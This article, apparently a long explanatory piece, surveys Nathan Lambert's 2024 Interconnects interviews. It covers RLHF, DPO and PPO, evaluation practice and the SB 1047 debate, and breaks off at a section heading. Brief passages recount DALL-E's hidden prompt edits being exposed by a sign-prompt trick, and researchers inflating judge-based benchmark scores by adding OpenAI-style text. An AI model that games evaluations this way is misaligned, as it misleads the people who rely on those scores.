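# Interconnects Interviews in 2024: Nathan Lambert's recorded conversations with AI researchers

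## How the interview series began and who appeared in 2024

Interconnects is a Substack newsletter about artificial intelligence by Nathan Lambert, an American machine learning researcher. Since December 2023 it has also carried long recorded interviews, mostly with people who build or test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ten of these interviews came out in 2024. Lambert's guests discussed three of that year's events soon after they happened: Meta's release of its Llama 3.1 models, the California governor's veto of the AI safety bill SB 1047, and OpenAI's release of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

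Lambert came to language models from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. In *Interviewing Andrew Carr of Cartwheel on the State of Generative AI*, he recalled that his first project at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, was a toolkit for simulated environments that never really succeeded. In the autumn of 2023 he joined the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle. There he worked on OLMo, a family of language models that Ai2 releases with their data and code, and Tülu, a series of recipes for turning such models into assistants. In May 2026, he was still writing in *Interconnects* of "the Olmo models we've built at Ai2".

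The podcast feed began as a way to listen to the essays, which a synthetic voice read aloud. In the Interconnects notes to the first interview, Lambert explained that he had left the "generative audio" off the companion essay because it relied heavily on plots. A month later, in January 2024, he told listeners that he had upgraded the voice and was fixing its pronunciation week by week. On 27 September he still thought he was a year or two away from having time to record the essays himself. He seems to have found the time sooner. The label "AI generated audio" last appears that year on an Interconnects essay of 2 October, and from the middle of the month the essays are tagged "Voiceover" instead.

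In *Interviewing Tri Dao and Michael Poli of Together AI*, Lambert (2023) told his first two guests that he wanted "more scientific voices" in a discussion that the media had begun to cover heavily. He wrote in the introduction that giving researchers a voice was "the best way to cut through the noise". In October 2024, he added a more practical reason for the interviews in *Interviewing Arvind Narayanan on making sense of AI hype*, saying that a recording date makes busy people find the time to talk.

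Lambert builds open models for a living, and he argued for openness in his interviews. He told Ross Taylor, a former Meta researcher, that he wanted transparency to prevent regulatory capture, in which an industry's largest firms shape the rules to suit themselves. He told Narayanan that fully documented models that anyone can rebuild could help policymakers, because early regulation could then be based on systems that outsiders, including social scientists, had studied in depth. He did not want Meta to take that role by default, because he doubted the company would welcome the government inspecting its models.

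Many of the guests were Lambert's friends, colleagues or allies, and this shows in the interviews. Lambert asked Riley Goodside of Scale AI, which sells training data and also ranks models, whether Scale's customers might have an edge on its leaderboard. Goodside said he did not know the process well enough to comment. Lambert moved on, remarking that people complain about everything and that the leaderboard did far more good than harm.

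### From base model to assistant

Most of the conversations assume that the listener knows how developers make a chatbot. Developers start with a *base model*, a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Given the question "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?", a base model may answer, or it may just as easily add three more laundry questions, because web pages often list questions one after another. In Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, Lambert drew on his work on OLMo to say that a base model will often respond to "hello" with text like that on 4chan, the anonymous message board.

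*Post-training* is all the training that comes afterwards. It usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For the wine stain, an example answer might be to blot the cloth, rinse it in cold water and avoid the dryer. After enough such examples, the model routinely answers questions.

Imitation is limited by its examples, and people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. So developers collect *preference data*, which consists of pairs of answers to the same question with the better one marked. They use many thousands of these pairs to train a second model, the *reward model*, to score any answer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to produce more answers like those that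 scored well. Direct preference optimization (DPO), an alternative that was spreading fast in early 2024, trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

Base models have become a little harder to distinguish from assistants. Goodside told Lambert that he once gave the base version of Llama 2 a prompt formatted like a chat, and it behaved much like ChatGPT. He attributed this to chatbot conversations having spread so widely online by then that a model picks up their style from its ordinary training text.

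If a model is *open-weight*, anyone can download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer may still keep the data and training code private, and people who use the term "open source" strictly reserve it for models that come with those too. In August 2024, Taylor asked whether the weights of a small Llama 3 model or the code that trained it would be more useful to the world, and Lambert chose the code. *Distillation*, in its original technical sense, means training a small model to match a larger one's token probabilities. Lambert explains that in everyday use the word covers almost any training on a stronger model's outputs.

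### The episodes and their transcripts

The series began on December 21, 2023. The first guests, Tri Dao and Michael Poli, worked at the AI infrastructure company Together AI on alternatives to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer (the standard design for language models) compares each token with every token before it. The computation this requires grows with the square of the text's length. Dao's design, Mamba, instead carries forward a summary of fixed size. He said that versions with up to about three billion parameters matched or slightly outperformed transformers trained on the same amount of text, but he called this an academic comparison and said the models were not strong in absolute terms.

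Castricato, whom Lambert called "the second guest", followed in March. *Interviews*, Lambert's index of the series, lists the last episode of 2024 as number 11. The numbers below for Ball, Goodside and Trask are inferred from their place in the sequence.

| No. | Guest | Published | Minutes | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tri Dao and Michael Poli | 21 December 2023 | 36 | Alternatives to attention |
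| 2 | Louis Castricato | 4 March 2024 | over 83 | Training from human preferences |
| 3 | Dean Ball | 27 June 2024 | – | California's SB 1047 |
| 4 | Sebastian Raschka | 1 August 2024 | – | Llama 3.1 and open models |
| 5 | Ross Taylor | 8 August 2024 | 62 | The science model Galactica; reasoning |
| 6 | Riley Goodside | 30 September 2024 | 69 | Prompting |
| 7 | Andrew Trask | 10 October 2024 | 60 | Privacy and access to data |
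| 8 | Arvind Narayanan | 17 October 2024 | 54 | AI hype, agents and policy |
| 9 | Andrew Carr | 31 October 2024 | 54 | Animation, creativity, research culture |
| 10 | Tim Dettmers | 7 November 2024 | 76 | Open models and efficient computing |
| 11 | Finbarr Timbers | 5 December 2024 | 69 | Reinforcement learning after o1 |

Six of the ten interviews from 2024 fall between the end of September and the first week of December, just after o1 came out. The production was modest. Lambert recorded Castricato on 27 February in the studio of another podcast, *Latent Space*, and Dettmers in an office at Ai2, where he warned that someone might walk in. Episodes appeared soon after recording (six days for Castricato, thirteen for Narayanan), so "the current models" nearly always means the models available in the month of publication.

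Lambert transcribed the interviews with smol-podcaster, an automatic transcription tool, then edited the transcripts by hand to varying degrees. The Taylor transcript reads cleanly and has bracketed corrections, but others are hard to follow for readers who don't already know the vocabulary. ChatGPT appears as "Chad2PT", RLHF as "ROHF", and the coding benchmark SWE-bench as "SweetBent". In the Castricato transcript, "modality" appears as "moDALLEty", apparently because someone replaced every "dali" with "DALLE", the name of OpenAI's image generator. The worst error is in the Carr episode, where the speech recognition model Whisper filled nearly six minutes with "Yeah". Lambert left it in to amuse his readers.

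Other errors are harder to notice than those. The transcript of Narayanan's interview has him saying "free training on internet data", where he must have said "pre-training", the first and largest stage of a model's training. It also attributes to him a sentence about not wanting to work on image generation that fits Lambert much better. It is safer to check the recording before quoting a transcript on a delicate point.

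### The autumn guests

Goodside worked in prompt engineering, which means wording instructions to a model. He argued that it offers a preview of future models. When a trick helps with every prompt, developers build it in and users forget they ever needed it. For example, before ChatGPT, a stray space at the end of a prompt could throw a model off. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published nonsense questions that GPT-3 had answered in earnest, including one about the second time someone transported the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt. As Goodside remembered it, a researcher at OpenAI fixed almost all of these failures by telling the model that it could reply "yo be real" to a silly question. With o1, following the older advice to tell a model to think step by step often made its answers worse. When Goodside gave o1 an easy problem along with three pages begging it to think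 forever, it thought for only three seconds.

Goodside also distrusted preference data as a measure of quality. On a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous models, he had seen someone marvel at a unicorn that one model drew in text characters. He searched for details of the drawing and found the same one, signed by a human artist, in a widely shared collection.

Trask leads OpenMined, which builds software that lets researchers study data they are not allowed to see. Interconnects' *Interviewing Andrew Trask on how language models should store (and access) information* (2024) explains OpenMined's premise that owners will open their data to research once software reduces the risks to privacy, security and intellectual property. The interview applies this premise to language models, including designs that keep knowledge in a separate data store.

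Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton and co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, said that agents, systems in which a model carries out a task over many steps, could do a great deal but were too unreliable for consumers or companies to use. He made the related claim that diffusion, the slow spread of a technology into actual use, limits how fast innovation can happen. Developers release a product to a hundred users, learn from its mistakes, improve it until it can serve a thousand, and so on. Self-driving cars had developed this way, and he was about 90 per cent confident that many other fields would too.

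Lambert doubted the comparison because software can spread much faster than cars. Narayanan replied that they perhaps disagreed about how much of medicine or law is purely digital, and that does seem to be their main disagreement. Narayanan's own research gives some support to each side. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers, his group took a general-purpose agent that performed poorly and more than doubled its score with a couple of person-days of work. He offered this as an example of how automation would arrive, one task at a time. But if adapting an agent to a task takes so little work, engineering will not be what slows automation. The speed limit he describes then has to come from the organizations that adopt the agents, where, he said, much of the necessary knowledge exists only in people's heads and in the relations between them.

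Carr, a co-founder of the animation company Cartwheel and formerly a researcher at OpenAI, tested new models on about a hundred poetry tasks. He had generated thousands of poems and considered three of them masterpieces. He concluded that a larger model helps little, because there is no good automatic measure of a poem to train against. Lambert connected this to his recurring question of which fields allow a *verifiable reward*, a score based on a check, such as whether a maths answer is correct, rather than on taste. Carr's evidence is one reader's judgement, but his reasoning matches the direction that training was taking. He was more hopeful about computer work, where he expected developers to widen the training material until it covered most useful tasks, at which point, he said, it would hardly matter whether the model was "just interpolating".

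Dettmers, then at Ai2, made the boldest forecast. He is known for his work on quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. In Interconnects' *Interviewing Tim Dettmers on open-source AI*, he said he had heard there would probably be no open Llama 4, and that "we are at the end of open source models now". He thought small open models might continue, but the public would not get one at the level of GPT-5. This did not especially trouble him, because he thought the existing models were good enough and saw more to gain from using them well.

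Dettmers was wrong about the ceiling. In December 2026, Lambert wrote in *Interconnects* that Amazon's open-weight Ergo was about six months behind the best closed models, on a measure by which it had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Chinese open-weight models had been four to six months behind. Dettmers had called the Chinese models "super competitive" just before making his forecast, so it is odd that he based it on one American company's plans.

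### The series after 2024

The pace dropped to four numbered interviews in 2025. Lambert's guests included the leaders of Ai2's own OLMo 2 project and Taylor, who appeared for a second time. In November he began a series of episodes on companies that build open models, starting with China's Ant Group and continuing with Arcee AI and Nvidia in early 2026. Ball returned in March 2026 to discuss open models and government control, and Timbers returned in June to compare the post-training recipes of leading models. By then the episodes were less like interviews, and Lambert put the word "interview" in quotation marks for the Timbers episode. From that summer he increasingly discussed the news with Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, and in December 2026 he announced that they would record monthly.

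## March 2024: Louis Castricato on training models from human preferences

Louis Castricato wrote public software for RLHF before ChatGPT made the method famous, and Lambert said that most of the information in his own first blog post on RLHF came from Castricato. Castricato came to the subject through fiction. In an early project, he used about a million stories, with editors' comments, to train a model to rank passages much as people did. In 2021 he tried PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, without success. TRL, the obvious library for it, was unmaintained and full of bugs.

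He and a colleague, Alex Havrilla, set out to add support for training across many GPUs and ended up rewriting the library as trlX. They built it on the computers of EleutherAI, an open research collective, and formed a group around it called CarperAI, which soon joined the image-generation company Stability AI. They intended trlX for companies with a thousand GPUs and their own engineers, but when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, most of the new interest came from bloggers. People wanted help with models of 400 million parameters while Castricato was training one of 40 billion. He returned to EleutherAI in the summer of 2023, and by the time of the interview he was also founding a start-up, Synth Labs.

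### Gemini's images

The conversation took place in late February 2024, during a dispute over Google's Gemini. Users had complained that it forced diversity into pictures of historical scenes, and then that it refused some requests about race. Castricato recognised the method from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which had secretly added demographic words to people's prompts. Users had exposed this with the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says", which made the added words, such as "black" or "Asian", appear on the sign.

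Castricato estimated that injecting words into the prompt gets a developer 90 per cent of the way in 1 per cent of the time. (This differs from the attack now known as prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions for a model to follow.) He thought the proper remedy was to balance the training data and the preference data, which a developer cannot do once the model is finished. He blamed the shortcut on nobody knowing how to control these models reliably. As far as he knew, the trick with the sign had worked on DALL-E until recently, and he took this as proof of how hard the problem was even for OpenAI. It may also mean that OpenAI found the quick fix good enough.

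Lambert thought the images were a distraction and worried more about text. Companies give their labellers instructions, and nobody can easily trace which data points produce which behaviour. Castricato had tried to do so by training several models on a preference dataset, with a different random tenth removed for each, and comparing them. The models behaved differently, but he found the differences very hard to measure and almost impossible to connect to the missing data. Two training runs on identical data can also differ, and he didn't mention controlling for that, so the experiment is better evidence of the difficulty of explaining the models' behaviour than of how much each tenth mattered.

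### From comparisons to a loss function

To learn from comparisons, developers need a way to turn them into numbers. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person choosing answer $y_w$ over answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores, $r_w$ and $r_l$:

$$\Pr(\text{person chooses } y_w) = \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

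Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. Developers train the reward model to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible under this formula. RLHF then looks for the model $\pi_\theta$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the model's own answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model can start producing strange text that the reward model scores too highly because it is unlike its training data.

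PPO pursues this goal by having the model write answers and the reward model score them. Another network, the value model, estimates the expected score of each unfinished answer. PPO uses these estimates to identify tokens that turned out better than expected and make them more likely. It also clips each update, so once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion, often 20 per cent, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective.

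DPO reaches for the same goal without the trials. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the RLHF objective has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Turned round, the equation gives the score in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

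The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which no computer could work out. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from a pair of answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)$$

Here $\Delta_w$ is the change in the log-probability of the chosen answer, measured from the reference model, and $\Delta_l$ is the same for the rejected answer. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 1. The difference is 3, and multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 0.3. Since $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.574, the loss is $-\ln 0.574$, or about 0.554. At the start of training both changes were zero and the loss was 0.693, so the model has improved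 on this pair. Changes of −1 and −4 would give the same loss, even though the chosen answer would have become less likely. DPO trains on the gap between the two answers, so the choice of pairs is important.

### PPO at scale and at home

CarperAI's hardest problems came from running PPO on models of 70 to 100 billion parameters, which Castricato said typically took about 100 GPUs. The team had to train the value model alone for a while before updating the main model. They also needed separate programs for generating answers and for training, so after each update they had to move the new weights into the generation program without rebuilding it. He didn't think either CarperAI or Nvidia had found a good way to do this. As he recalled, about 80 per cent of the processing time went on ordinary CPU work while expensive GPUs sat idle.

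He also offered to "spill some secrets" and said that the way to make PPO work was early stopping, which meant launching 300 runs, killing 99 per cent of them and keeping the three that looked promising. He said an experienced team could usually tell within three or four updates whether a run was worth continuing. He was convinced that OpenAI worked like this, though he didn't know whether it still used PPO.

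From this he concluded that PPO made no sense for "random hackers". DPO gave them most of the benefit with a fraction of the computing power. They could calculate the reference model's probabilities in advance, so only one model had to be in memory. People were already fine-tuning models on gaming cards.

Three months later, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), including Lambert, compared the two methods in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started with a 13-billion-parameter assistant that averaged 56.8 across six benchmark categories, and trained it with each algorithm on the same five datasets.

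| Preference data | Average after DPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (votes by site visitors) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange (votes on web answers) | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH (paid annotators, for Anthropic) | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (synthetic) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO every time, by 0.7 points on average. It helped most with coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), but scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. It also needed far more computing time. On UltraFeedback, PPO took three days on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips, plus about ten hours to train the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. Someone with little money would gain much more from changing datasets, which made a difference of over six points in these tests, than from changing algorithms.

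Castricato was therefore right about what hobbyists should do, but his account of hundreds of failed runs fits this study less well. Ivison and colleagues described a simple implementation that trained stably after a modest search for settings, although some runs collapsed when they trained for longer than one pass through the data. Their model was also five to eight times smaller than CarperAI's largest, so both accounts can be true. His advice didn't anticipate that reinforcement learning would come to need less computing power. From early 2025, open libraries offered GRPO, a relative of PPO that needs no value model and, with verifiable rewards, no reward model either. Hobbyists could then run it on small models at home.

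The argument over DPO and PPO continued all year. In August, in Lambert's *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, Taylor said that outsiders read too much into famous labs' choices when they assume that a company uses DPO because it found DPO fundamentally better. The usual reason, he said, is practicality, because PPO on a model with 405 billion parameters requires fitting a reward model and a value model into memory beside it. Sometimes the reason is office politics or the preference of whoever is in charge. Lambert agreed and thought the debate "overblown". Taylor knew Meta from experience, but he offered this as a general rule and gave no examples from other labs.

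### A thumbs-up and a lost rival

Castricato had hopes for two other methods. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs, so it can use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that chatbots already collect. Its loss function draws on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses from a reference point. In *KTO* (2024), Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues found that the method matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and that it could do without up to 90 per cent of the good examples.

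Castricato and the KTO paper's first author were planning open datasets for the method, perhaps with simulated data from a product. He warned that nobody knew how to evaluate training on such a signal. Researchers still use KTO, but it has not become the dominant method. *MR-Align* (2025) built on it to make reasoning models more factual. In *Lecture 8* of his 2026 course on post-training, however, Lambert listed KTO among the alternatives to paired preference data that developers seldom use extensively.

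The other method, implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), is older than DPO. It learns Q-values, which estimate how much reward will follow if the model writes a particular token next. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022) explains that these estimates adjust the original model's output directly, so there is no second model to train. Castricato compared ILQL to attaching a steering head to the model.

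Castricato believed that ILQL had been unlucky, and said everyone would have used it instead of DPO if it had appeared a week after ChatGPT rather than some months before. Timing can't be the only reason it wasn't widely adopted. DPO came out in May 2023, at the height of the excitement, and by Lambert's account it still took months to catch on, until Hugging Face released Zephyr, a popular model that used it. Castricato also conceded that ILQL was harder to implement and had problems with stability.

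### What goes into the pairs

Castricato's main complaint about the field was that it had moved from PPO to DPO and kept the old data. A PPO dataset trains a reward model to tell good answers from bad in general, whereas with DPO the language model itself has to learn from the dataset what a better answer looks like. At EleutherAI he had wondered whether developers should think about data the same way for both methods, and his answer was "an unequivocal no". He wanted them to revise a good answer to be worse, or a bad one to be better, so that the two versions differed in the way that mattered. He had just done this at EleutherAI to teach models not to mention a thing when told to avoid it, which is known as the "pink elephant" problem.

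The table above is evidence against the strong form of his claim, because the five datasets rank in the same order under both algorithms. The recipe has held up better. Lambert noted in July that Meta had ranked human-edited answers above the chosen ones when training Llama 3.1. In his 2026 lecture, he describes a similar technique: a developer adds an instruction such as "respond in all lowercase", samples one answer with it and one without, and marks the one that complies as preferred.

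Castricato also discussed whose preferences the data contains. He recalled a conversation at EleutherAI about HH, Anthropic's widely used collection of "helpful" and "harmless" comparisons. A colleague, who he thought was South African, had found nothing in it that would identify a person as South African but a great deal that would identify one as American. Castricato blamed the prompts, saying that the people in San Francisco who wrote them had unknowingly narrowed the data to what mattered there. He said there is no paper on this, only a chat message somewhere on Discord.

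Ivison and colleagues provide firmer evidence that the source of the votes matters. Their assistant's safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1 after DPO on visitors' votes from the 2024 Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, but rose slightly after training on Anthropic's HH data. The visitors apparently liked answers that Anthropic's annotators did not.

Five months after the Castricato interview, in Lambert's *Interviewing Sebastian Raschka on the state of open LLMs*, the engineer and author Sebastian Raschka asked whether a downloaded preference dataset works at all, given that other models wrote both answers in every pair. He had tried to get a small model to prefer sentences in the style of Yoda and failed, probably because it had never written such grammar. He had more success teaching it to be more polite. Lambert replied that the big labs all used *on-policy* data, meaning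 answers from the model being trained. Yet the two most popular open datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, came from large mixtures of other models. Lambert guessed that the mixtures always contained something close enough, but said that nobody knew.

Ivison and colleagues had already divided UltraFeedback by whether strong, middling or weak models wrote the answers, and the results differed by less than a point. A year later, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) explained this more fully in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*: a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when both are worse than what it would write.

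Their simplest experiment counted bold headings. A small Llama model used 5.9 per answer on average. When the researchers fine-tuned it to imitate answers with three headings, the average dropped to 4.4, as one would expect. When they used DPO to make it prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, the average rose to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Training on pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect, and reversing the preference brought the average down to 1.1.

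The team then tried this on the partly trained 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, Ai2's assistant, by replacing its preference data. The original data used answers from strong models and about $10,000 worth of judgements by GPT-4o. Instead of using a judge, the team always labelled a 3-billion-parameter model's answers as better than those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family. The results matched Tülu 3's across 11 benchmarks.

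Preference data from other models does work, even if those models aren't good, as long as one is reliably better than the other and the better one isn't much worse than the model in training. Castricato's instinct that DPO learns from contrast was sound. Ai2 used the method in Olmo 3 in late 2025, and Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, listed the problems that came up. Some models' outputs gave their name as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen, and other models picked up a bias towards length. The best starting model for DPO was not always the one that scored highest before it. The use of DPO in Olmo 3 also bears on another of Raschka's doubts. He had hesitated to give DPO a chapter in his book because he wasn't sure anyone would still use it in a year.

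### Benchmarks that reward style

Castricato and Lambert both distrusted the scores researchers used to compare these methods, especially those from AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model and picks the better ones. By early 2024 good models won more than 90 per cent of the time, so the organizers had switched to a much stronger reference model, GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge. Lambert said that RLHF is very good at matching style, and that a model that writes like OpenAI's will score well with OpenAI's judge. Castricato said that his team at Stability AI once put words to the effect of "as an AI agent trained by OpenAI" in front of the text before an evaluation, and the scores improved.

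He was equally sceptical of *self-rewarding* models, which write answers, judge them, and then train on their own judgements. He suspected that they overfitted to benchmarks for which their makers had carefully prepared the prompts and data. Lambert gave them more credit, because Meta's paper on the idea had shown a real gain against GPT-4 Turbo, which proved that the method could raise scores very effectively. It was still unclear whether the models had become more useful, and he wished that Meta had released them so that people could find out.

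Ivison and colleagues saw this problem when they ran PPO for three passes through the data. The AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising throughout, but the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, peaked halfway through the first pass, and the score on school mathematics peaked at the end of that pass. A team that tracked only AlpacaEval would have trained well past the best model. Lambert told Taylor that Ai2's PPO models did well on such metrics but were "so yappy" and did not follow requests to be concise.

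These benchmarks still had some merit. Their makers had checked them against human judgements, at least on a sample. Before they existed, Lambert recalled, researchers could only chat with a model and hope for the best. Style also matters to people who use chatbots, so measuring it has some value, but relying on that measure alone caused problems. By July 2024 Lambert preferred IFEval, which uses instructions that a short program can check, such as a limit of 300 words. Human votes also remained in use. The site that ran Chatbot Arena became a company, Arena, which by 2026 was selling evaluations at a rate of about $100 million a year.

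Castricato objected to more than style. He said no existing benchmark would have revealed a problem like the one Air Canada had recently had with its chatbot. He wanted evaluations based on what a particular company's chatbot was for, and he was building them at Synth Labs. Nathan Lile, the chief executive, told M12, an investor in Synth Labs, that the company grew out of his and Castricato's work at EleutherAI. Castricato said its customers meant something different by "alignment" than researchers did, because they wanted a model that understood their business, broke no laws and caused no public embarrassment.

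He also continued his research on revisions. He and Lambert were planning an open version of constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticize and revise answers according to written principles. Users of the open version would be able to remove principles they disliked. At the end of July 2024 they released a follow-up to the pink elephant work, in which a language model plans a conversation, writes it from the plan, and can then revise it.

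## Summer 2024: Dean Ball on SB 1047 and Sebastian Raschka on Llama 3.1

Almost everyone who used Castricato's methods outside a large company started from a base model that another company had released for free. In the summer of 2024, Lambert recorded two episodes relevant to whether companies would keep releasing such models and how useful they were. In the first, he discussed SB 1047 with Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank at George Mason University. Many developers of open models feared that the California bill would stop companies from releasing their best weights. A month later, Lambert and Sebastian Raschka discussed Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters and was free to download.

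### SB 1047 on 27 June 2024

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February 2024. Its three sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on catastrophic risks from AI. Legislators rewrote the bill several times. The 20 June version was current when Ball's episode came out on 27 June, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, explains the amendments behind that version.

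The bill applied to *covered models*, defined until 2027 as models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. No existing model was that large. The committee estimated that the most advanced models were at roughly a tenth of the computing limit, and Meta later reported 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for its 405-billion-parameter Llama. An earlier draft had also covered any model likely to be as capable as one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2024, so it would have reached smaller developers as training became more efficient. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called the switch to a cost test "the big change".

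Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that specified tests. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a *critical harm* and put reasonable safeguards in place. Critical harms included mass casualties from biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks that caused at least $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. Developers also had to certify compliance every year to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. From 2028 they would need a certificate from an outside auditor. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and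 30 per cent for later ones.

Fine-tuning was the hard part of SB 1047 for open models. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations became the developer of a new one and took over responsibility for it. Below that, the result was a "derivative", and the original developer still had to guard against the harm it might do. Hardly anyone would have used that many operations, because fine-tuning a model of Llama's size on a billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, or one twelve-thousandth of the threshold.

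The committee noted that OpenAI's models begin to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, about 200,000 tokens, whereas GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion. A company that released its model's weights would have to anticipate what other people could do with them using almost a third of the computing power needed for a covered model, and the committee wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible." Its remedy was to let the Frontier Model Division revise the thresholds from 2027. The committee was more reassuring about the shutdown requirement, which applied only to copies the developer controlled, so downloaded models would not need a kill switch.

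### Ball's case and Calvin's replies

The notes to Interconnects' *Interviewing Dean Ball on AI policy* list topics including SB 1047's origins, fine-tuning, a minor AI disaster, Meta's plans, Chinese open models and Anthropic's strategy, but they don't summarise Ball's answers. He argued against the bill in detail on another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, where he debated Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, in the spring of 2024. They discussed a draft that predated the June amendments.

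Ball objected mainly to a central regulator for a general-purpose technology. The United States has no department of electricity or of the internet, he said, and existing agencies should deal with AI in their own fields, through "5,000,000 small things" rather than one big law. He expected professions threatened by AI to use a central regulator against it. Calvin replied that the bill created no such regulator. The new division would receive certifications but issue no licences and make no rules, and enforcement would come mostly through the courts. Ball pointed out that a recent amendment let the division change the computing threshold. The June version strengthened his point by also giving the division power over auditor accreditation, though the committee placed a five-member board above the division.

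He also objected to using fees from AI companies to pay the division's staff. He thought this would tempt the division to serve those companies and would also free it from the annual budget process. If legislators later worried less about AI, they would find it hard to shrink the division.

On timing, Ball compared AI with nuclear power. He said the country had created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and effectively outlawed nuclear energy after major accidents, whereas there had been no "AI Chernobyl" yet. But Congress created the commission in 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, and an earlier agency had licensed reactors since the 1950s. The comparison better supports a different worry, that a limited accident can provoke a severe reaction, since regulation became much stricter after Three Mile Island even though the accident caused no known deaths. Calvin argued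 that legislators could not wait until everyone was comfortable, because AI was improving exponentially and laws take a long time to pass and longer to implement.

Ball and Calvin came closest to agreement on where in the chain to regulate. Calvin said that governments place duties on the people who enrich nuclear material, rather than just waiting to prosecute terrorists who use plutonium. Ball accepted the principle but replied that plutonium is not a consumer product. He supported new federal rules for machines that make DNA, under which suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences. Regulating the models themselves, he said, was like "regulating metallurgy rather than missiles". His argument is good where a dangerous step needs special equipment, as making a virus does. It is weaker for cyberattacks, which Ball listed as his top worry, because an attacker may need little more than a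 computer and a model.

Ball thought the $500 million threshold was lower than it sounded, because "critical infrastructure" covered hospitals, banks and telecoms, and a few days' failure at a wastewater plant might cause that much damage. He supported this with an estimate that cybercrime cost the world $9 trillion in 2023. Lambert doubted the estimate, which would be nearly a tenth of the world's output, and Ball conceded that it might be wrong, though his point about the plant doesn't depend on it.

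Ball also doubted that the bill would offer much protection from foreign governments, since the Chinese Communist Party would not care about qualifying for a Californian exemption. That is true of models built in China, but the bill's duty to protect weights from theft would have applied to the American models that a foreign government might want to steal.

### From the veto to SB 53

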